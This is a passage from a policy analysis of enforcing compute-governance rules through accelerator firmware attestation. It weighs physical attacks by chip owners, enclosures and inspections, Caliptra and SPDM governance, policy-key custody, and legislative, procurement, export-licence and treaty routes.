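The attacker's time with the device matters most for fault injection. Kisliakov and colleagues point out that software defences only make each attempt less likely to succeed, and that an attacker who keeps the device can keep trying. If one attempt in 100,000 works and the attacker can try once a second, a thief with an hour has about a 3.5% chance of success, while an owner would succeed after about 28 hours on average. A defence that made each attempt ten times less likely to succeed would reduce the thief's chance to less than 0.4%, but would increase the owner's average time only to about 12 days.

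These figures are invented, but there is evidence that the danger is real. In one S.A.F.E. review, Kondziela and colleagues tried to bypass a device's secure boot by fault injection and soon showed that such attacks were plausible. Researchers have also used physical attacks to forge attestation reports from commercial server hardware.

Kisliakov and colleagues recommend putting the defences in hardware, for example sensors that detect abnormal voltage or timing. Such sensors react to the attack itself, so repeated attempts don't help the attacker as much. They have to be part of the chip from the start.

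### What still holds against the owner

Some of the guarantees described in earlier sections don't depend on who has the chip. Others depend on it completely.

| Guarantee | Does it hold against a determined owner? |
|---|---|
| Only the vendor can sign firmware as the vendor | Yes, as long as the vendor protects its key |
| Nobody can alter a signed report on its way to the verifier | Yes, while the chip's private key stays secret |
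| Firmware can't read the chip's device secret | Yes, unless the start-up code or circuits have a flaw |
| Nobody can copy the device secret out of the chip | Doubtful once the owner opens the package |
| The chip starts only authorised, up-to-date firmware | Doubtful against repeated fault injection |
| The reported hash matches the firmware that is running | Only if secure boot holds and the chip's key is still secret |
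| The authority receives a report from every chip | No, because the owner can withhold one |

The guarantees that survive rest on mathematics or on keys kept somewhere else. The doubtful ones rest on the chip's physical strength.

An owner would still find it hard to use physical attacks on a large scale. Each chip has its own device secret, so copying one secret lets the owner impersonate only one accelerator. The accelerator also has to keep working after being opened, because a false identity for a broken chip frees no computing power. If a laboratory needed a day for each chip, 10,000 accelerators would take it more than 27 years, and ten laboratories would need nearly three. Later chips might be easier than the first few, because a whole class of chips shares part of the protection around the secret.

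An owner with a working exploit for a software flaw can use it in an afternoon on every accelerator that runs the same code. For a rule about large clusters, an authority should therefore probably worry more about flaws in firmware and start-up code than about physical attacks that involve opening chip packages. The opposite may be true if compromising a handful of chips is enough to break the rule.

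### Enclosures and inspections

A tamper-resistant enclosure would make physical attacks slower and easier to detect. The simplest kind leaves visible damage when someone opens it. A more ambitious kind has sensors that erase the device secret when they detect tampering, as some hardware security modules already do. The accelerator could then no longer prove its identity, and the authority would see that a registered chip had stopped attesting.

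Enclosures that erase secrets when they detect tampering are harder to build around an accelerator than around a small security module. A modern accelerator can give off about a kilowatt of heat, so the enclosure needs openings for cooling as well as for power and fast data links, and each opening is a possible way in. The sensors also need a battery so that an attacker can't disable them by turning off the power. False alarms would be expensive. If a knock during a repair erased the secret, no verifier would accept the accelerator, even though it still worked, unless the vendor could safely give it a new identity.

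An enclosure with no sensors depends on in-person inspection. Inspectors could photograph a randomly patterned seal when the chip is installed and check the seal against the photograph at each visit. A determined owner may be able to break the seal, as long as it is too difficult to repair or copy before the inspectors return.

Inspectors would need to examine the chips physically as well as request signed reports from them. If an owner had copied a chip's keys, edited firmware on that chip could use them to sign a false report, even if the inspector had brought the cable. An intact seal would make such copying unlikely. Inspectors could also take a few accelerators to a laboratory, which would open them and compare them with the vendor's design, using the same methods that an evasive owner might try.

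## Deciding who holds the keys and whether the industry would agree

A policy authority can't put its own key into an accelerator without help. It could hold a share in the owner's key if the owner agreed, or a manifest key if the vendor endorsed it. A third key slot would require either a new version of Caliptra or a chipmaker willing to build the check itself. All of these companies would either be subject to the rule or sell chips to companies that are.

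### Who can change Caliptra

Anyone who signs CHIPS Alliance's contributor agreement can propose a change to Caliptra in one of the project's public code repositories. The proposal has to explain the reason for the change, the alternatives, how to test it and who will maintain the feature. An authority that proposed a third key slot would need its own engineers, or a company willing to lend some.

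A technical committee of the four founding companies, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, reviews the proposals. CHIPS Alliance says the committee decides major technical issues by a three-quarters vote. If each company has one vote, it takes two to block a change, so Nvidia would need another company, such as AMD, to help it stop a third key slot.

No committee member could speak for a regulator. Google and Microsoft design chips and also run clouds that use them, so a firmware rule would affect each company as both a vendor and an owner. Outsiders can attend the project's weekly meetings and argue their case, but they can't vote.

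CHIPS Alliance has a separate council for all its projects. Each Platinum Member and each project appoints one voter to the council, according to CHIPS Alliance. A seat there would give an authority some influence over the alliance's general technical policy, but the four founders would still decide what goes into Caliptra.

A favourable vote might not achieve much anyway, because it doesn't oblige anyone to use the result. An authority therefore needs the chipmaker's consent more than the committee's. If three companies approved a third key slot, Nvidia could keep using its own root of trust, as it does on the H100.

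### Who can change SPDM and OCP's requirements

Engineers from DMTF's member companies write SPDM in a working group, so a government that wanted a new command would probably need a member to propose it. The ISO and IEC committee, where national standards bodies vote, also adopted a version of SPDM, but DMTF had already finished that version, so the votes came too late to affect the design.

New SPDM functions can also start outside DMTF, as OCP's scheme for certifying device identities did. An authority could likewise define a command for delivering an operating licence, test it with a willing vendor and offer it to DMTF once it worked.

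At OCP, a few companies can start a specification without waiting for the rest of the industry. On 15 October 2026, Marvell, Microsoft and Oracle announced that they had formed a group under OCP's security track to standardise a hardware security module inside each server (Design & Reuse, *Marvell, Microsoft and Oracle Establish OCP Working Group*). They planned to release a first draft around OCP's summit that week and version 1.0 later, and invited other organisations to join.

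### Working without permission

An authority could use a standard without changing it by publishing a profile, a document that selects from the standard's options and makes some of them compulsory. OCP's attestation profile already does this for SPDM. A government could publish its own profile for accelerators that required signed measurements, the debug status and a count of how many times the chip has started. It could do this without anyone's vote, but vendors would need a reason to comply.

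Caliptra's open licence, Apache 2.0, lets anyone modify the design and build it into a chip. A government could therefore pay engineers to add a third key slot and publish the result. But it would then need a chipmaker to use the modified version without the Caliptra name, and someone to merge every later security fix into it.

| Approach | Who has to agree | What it could add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
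| Change the standard | Three of Caliptra's four founders, or DMTF's members for SPDM | New commands, fuses or circuits in the common design | Chipmakers can leave the feature out |
| Publish a profile | Only the organisation that publishes it | A common list of required features | It can't add hardware |
| Modify the open code | Nobody, within the licence | Anything the engineers can design | No chipmaker has to build it |

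A profile seems the best place to start. It would specify the evidence the authority wants from vendors and show which chips already provide it. If the authority started with a third key slot instead, it would spend years negotiating before it received any reports.

### Features that buyers asked for

These projects have added new functions when customers wanted them. CHIPS Alliance put OCP L.O.C.K., a scheme for managing the keys that encrypt storage drives, on the roadmap for Caliptra 2.1, even though it is well outside Caliptra's original purpose of identifying a chip and measuring its firmware. Another entry for the same version reads "TBD based on Feedback", so the founders evidently expected users to influence what went in.

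The new server security module has a similar history. Most servers today get their encryption keys from a security module elsewhere on the network or keep them in less protected memory. Marvell, Microsoft and Oracle want the keys to stay inside certified hardware in the server that uses them. Microsoft put its own module in all new Azure servers in 2025 and worked on a shared standard afterwards, which suggests that a single large buyer can get a function started.

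Governments have influenced these designs too. The server module has to meet Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment, and Marvell's Cary Ussery gave regulatory compliance as one reason for building it. Caliptra's roadmap says that its quantum-resistant algorithms comply with CNSA 2.0, the National Security Agency's list of approved algorithms for national security systems. The project designed Caliptra to meet these published requirements, although the agency doesn't sit on its committee.

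This is the most encouraging precedent for a governance rule, but better encryption, L.O.C.K. and the server module all protect the owner as well as the government. None of them lets an outsider restrict what the owner does. The three companies do promise that a server will be able to prove the integrity of its workloads "to any relying party". A regulator could be one, but the announcement gives nobody a right to demand the proof.

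CHIPS Alliance, DMTF and OCP don't appear to have taken a public position on whether an outside authority should use their standards to enforce a rule on owners. Individual companies have said little about firmware rules either. Nvidia has said the most on related questions, and its position on tracking chips has changed.

### Kill switches and backdoors

Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes Nvidia's 2025 slogan: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The slogan applies to some governance designs much better than to others.

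An expiring licence is a kill switch, because the authority can stop an accelerator by not renewing it. Requiring a third signature on firmware gives the authority less control, because firmware that already has all three signatures keeps working. In a report-only design, the chip signs a statement of which firmware it runs, and the authority has no control over the chip. Any penalty comes from a court, a regulator or a supplier.

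| Design | What the authority could do to the owner | What a thief with the authority's key could do |
|---|---|---|
| Report-only | Detect unapproved firmware and seek a penalty | Publish false lists of approved firmware |
| Third signature on firmware | Refuse new firmware, including security fixes | Approve firmware, if the vendor and owner also sign it |
| Expiring licence | Stop the chip by not renewing the licence | Renew licences for chips that should stop |

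None of these keys would let a thief run their own firmware on an ordinary customer's accelerator, as long as the chip required the authority's signature in addition to the others. A master key that could replace the vendor's signature would be far more dangerous, and an authority does not need one.

The charge of "spyware" is harder to rebut for a report-only design. A firmware hash contains no customer data, but a series of reports from every chip could show how many accelerators a company has, where it keeps them and how often it restarts them. An authority could reduce the problem by collecting only the fields it needs and using verifier software that owners can inspect.

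Nvidia has accepted something close to a report-only design for location. It will require cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which it said on 30 November 2026 already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It also said it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the programme as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

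The announcement doesn't mention kill switches, so there is no reason to think Nvidia has dropped its objection to them. It doesn't mention firmware either. But the H100 can already sign a report of its firmware, so adding that report to the same audits looks like a small technical step.

Report-only designs are weakest against an owner who doesn't fear the penalty. A smuggler's accelerator can run any firmware it accepts and send no reports. The authority would learn that a registered chip was missing, which is useful, but the chip would keep working.

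### A stolen or abused policy key

Every capable intelligence service would want to steal a key that can affect accelerators around the world. A thief could use it to approve firmware that lacks the 64-neighbour limit for an owner who wanted it, as long as the vendor had signed the firmware too. The government that held the key could also abuse it, for example by refusing to approve a security fix until a company gave way in an unrelated dispute.

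Splitting the key among several holders makes theft much harder. In the earlier example from Petrie and Aarne, seven governments hold keys and any five can approve a change. Suppose a thief has a probability *p* of stealing each government's key in a given year, and the thefts are independent. The chance of getting at least five is

21*p*⁵(1 − *p*)² + 7*p*⁶(1 − *p*) + *p*⁷

If *p* is 2%, this is about one in 15 million, compared with a one in 50 chance that a single key is stolen.

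The real improvement would be smaller, because the thefts wouldn't be independent. If all seven governments kept their keys in the same model of security module, one flaw could expose every key. They would do better to buy modules from different suppliers and have different staff run them.

Splitting the key also limits abuse. Suppose four allied governments and three of their rivals hold the seven keys. Neither side has the five signatures needed to approve firmware without the other, but either can block every approval. A dispute between them could leave data centres around the world without security fixes.

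Ordinary failures could also cause delays. If each government is unable to sign on 5% of days, at least three will be unavailable at once on one or two days a year, and nobody will be able to approve anything. That would be tolerable for planned firmware releases, but much less so for licences that expired every day.

The authority would also need a way to replace a stolen key. A key hash in a chip's fuses is permanent, so the factory would have to include spares, as in Caliptra's vendor key list.

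Having the vendor hold the key on the government's behalf would avoid most of this work, and a condition on the vendor's signature would operate this way. But some American lawmakers have little confidence in the largest vendor. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, the chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether "supposedly American companies" could be entrusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

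### Customers in other countries

A foreign buyer may reasonably ask why an American agency should have any say over its data centre. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, an accelerator Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. A documented policy key would make such allegations easier to believe, and Nvidia's foreign competitors could advertise that their chips have no such key.

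Because Caliptra's code is open, a foreign government could read it and confirm that the policy key does only what the specification describes. But Caliptra is a small part of an accelerator, and the rest of the design is usually secret. The government would also need to open some chips to check that the factory had built what the code describes.

Sharing control would probably reassure buyers more. The buyer's own government could hold one of the seven keys or receive the same reports as the American authority. The American authority would then find it harder to act secretly, but would also have less freedom to act against a company whose government protected it.

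The United States could also apply the rule to accelerators at home. A customer in Malaysia would have less to complain about if American data centres had to pass the same firmware check. But American cloud companies, two of which sit on Caliptra's committee, would have more reason to oppose the rule.

### Resale and the narrow scope of Caliptra

A policy key that stayed in the chip would conflict with OCP's rule that a buyer must be able to take complete control, and might lower the chip's resale price. An authority also needs the most help with used chips, because each sale makes them harder to trace.

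An authority could reduce the conflict by giving up any power over sales. Its key would restrict which firmware the chip could run, whoever owned it, and the seller would only have to report the new owner's name. The authority could also promise to release old accelerators after a fixed number of years. It would then need to keep its key in a record it could later cancel, like the one in CHIPS Alliance's ownership-transfer scheme, rather than in fuses, which it can't erase.

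The founders' caution about scope may be harder to overcome. Four competitors agreed on Caliptra partly because it did so little and let each keep its own policies and secure boot. A feature for enforcing government policy would bring in arguments about trade and national security. A company that disliked the result might leave the project, and everyone would lose some of the benefit of a shared design.

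The usual answer is to make the feature optional. L.O.C.K. wouldn't affect a company that makes no storage drives, and a policy slot could stay blank on chips that didn't need one. Companies would be more likely to accept an optional slot, but they would probably leave it blank until a customer or a government required them to fill it. The argument would then move from the standards committee to the people who buy and license chips.

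### Where American law stands

Pressure on chipmakers has grown quickly in Washington, mostly because of smuggling. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, saying on an earlier trip to Taiwan that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". By the December hearing, according to Mollman (2026) in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, he acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with export controls.

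The Chip Security Act is the bill closest to a firmware rule. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Newsroom America reported that in November the Senate was considering it and two other chip-security bills for the annual defence bill.

The defence bill is a good vehicle for the chip measures because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. By October, the 2027 bill had passed the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The chip measures still needed Tim Scott's approval. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on 4 December that Scott had agreed to attach three export-control bills and that House and Senate leaders had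 already accepted them. Congress was expected to release the text within days. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) cites Politico's report that this was the first time Scott had signalled support.

The March version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips. The mechanism would have to show whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip. Rehman quotes a definition that covers software, firmware, hardware and physical mechanisms. Commerce could choose location signals, or it could choose periodic audits, which would not require changing the chip.

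Firmware attestation could fit this definition, but the bill doesn't require it. Commerce would have one good reason to ask for it, because altered firmware could turn off a location signal. Requiring proof of which firmware is running would make a firmware-based signal more reliable and could later support other rules.

Two passages in the bill would limit what Commerce could demand. The first restricts it to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the act becomes law, which appears to rule out a key slot that nobody has built. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, the second bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's "capability or functionality", such as a kill switch or geofencing (making a chip stop working outside a permitted area).

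The campaign group says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes only means that the bill doesn't require them. Nvidia could still add one voluntarily. The word "functionality" matters more to an authority than this distinction does. A limit of 64 linked accelerators plainly restricts what a chip can do, so Commerce probably couldn't use the bill to impose one. It could more plausibly use the bill to require signed reports.

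The bill's sponsors concede in a letter from the Office of Senator Tom Cotton that "no tool is foolproof". Separately, the administration's AI plan directs the executive branch to explore location verification for AI chips, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has confirmed that this work is under way.

Another proposed measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class accelerators to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The United States still allows sales of the older H200 to China case by case. New Commerce Department rules on remote access cover customers who rent accelerators abroad instead of importing them. The rules affect Malaysia and Singapore, among other places, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia says it is applying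 these rules worldwide and supports writing them into law. It also says it trusts Congress to decide which chips companies may export to countries of concern, and how many.

### Buying rules

A government or a cloud company can refuse to buy accelerators that don't meet a published profile. This requires no new law, and the vendor agrees because it wants the sale. If the chips already support signed measurements, the buyer could include the requirement in its next contract. If the requirement depended on a new hardware feature, the buyer would have to wait several years for chips that have it.

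A feature can spread beyond the buyer who asked for it, because it is often cheaper for a vendor to make one design for everyone. Caliptra's quantum-resistant signatures, for example, are available to companies that have never sold anything to the National Security Agency. But one buyer's obligation to use a feature doesn't bind the others, so a company that buys its accelerators under a different contract can turn reporting off or never turn it on.

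Contracts can also restrict the buyer. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* says cloud companies in the region must reportedly join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. A vendor could make approved firmware another such condition within months. But it could also drop these conditions if it began losing customers over them, and a company that got its chips through a smuggler would never have signed the contract.

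### Export licences

An export licence is stronger because the seller can't legally ship without it. Where the government has legal discretion, as with H200 sales to China, it could make approved firmware and regular reports a condition of each licence. A customer abroad would have to accept the condition to get the chips. If the customer stopped reporting, the government could refuse to license the next shipment.

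The refusal only matters to a customer that wants more chips. A company that already has all the accelerators it needs might break the condition anyway. Licences also don't cover accelerators that stay in the exporting country or come from a country with no such rule. And a complete ban prevents the government from setting conditions. If Congress prohibits Blackwell sales to China, any Blackwell chips that reach China will have been smuggled, and their owners won't have agreed to any conditions.

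### Statutes

A statute could cover accelerators inside the country, including those a company designs for its own use. It could require reporting, give inspectors a right of entry and set fines. It could also require chipmakers to include a third key slot, whatever Caliptra's committee decided. No other domestic route could do all of this.

Legislation would be slow. If the Chip Security Act becomes law in December 2026 and Commerce takes the full year, the first requirement will take effect about 31 months after the bill was introduced, even though the bill has support from both parties, a popular purpose and no compulsory new hardware. Opponents also have many chances to weaken a bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed this one, and Rehman suspects that industry pressure is why the March 2026 version has longer deadlines than the original.

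Nvidia privately assured Representative Foster that it could track its chips, but that doesn't help much in a dispute with industry over a firmware rule. Newsroom America reports that the company's representatives never put the assurance in writing, while the industry association's doubts were public. An authority that wants a firmware rule should ask vendors for written answers about what their chips can do.

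### International agreement

Only an international agreement could bind American and Chinese data centres to the same rule. Each participating government would have to trust evidence from chips designed by another country's companies, and neither the American nor the Chinese government is likely to accept a policy key held by the other.

Some components would be easier to agree on than others. SPDM is already an international standard, so the format of the evidence needn't favour either side. The governments could share the power to approve firmware so that neither could reach the required number of signatures alone. They would still have to agree on what to do when one side refused to sign, and on whether each side's inspectors could open the other's chips.

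The governments could begin with reports alone. Each would publish a list of approved firmware, and inspectors from the other side would test a sample of accelerators against it. This would not give a rival the power to stop anyone's data centre, and that power is probably the hardest thing to negotiate.

| Route | Likely speed with features that chips already have | Whose consent it needs | Which accelerators it reaches |
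|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Months | The buyer and the vendor | Those bought under the contract |
| Export licence | Months, if the government already has the power | The exporting government, and the vendor and customer if they want the sale | New exports from that country |
| Statute | Two to three years, judging by the Chip Security Act | The legislature | Any within the country's jurisdiction, and exports |
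| International agreement | Unknown, probably several years | Every participating government | Those in every participating country |

A government in a hurry could combine the two faster routes by publishing a profile, buying only accelerators that meet it, and requiring reports in the same format from customers who need an export licence. Vendors would then have to support the format for some of their best customers, and a later statute could extend the duty to everyone else. A new key slot would take years longer by any route.
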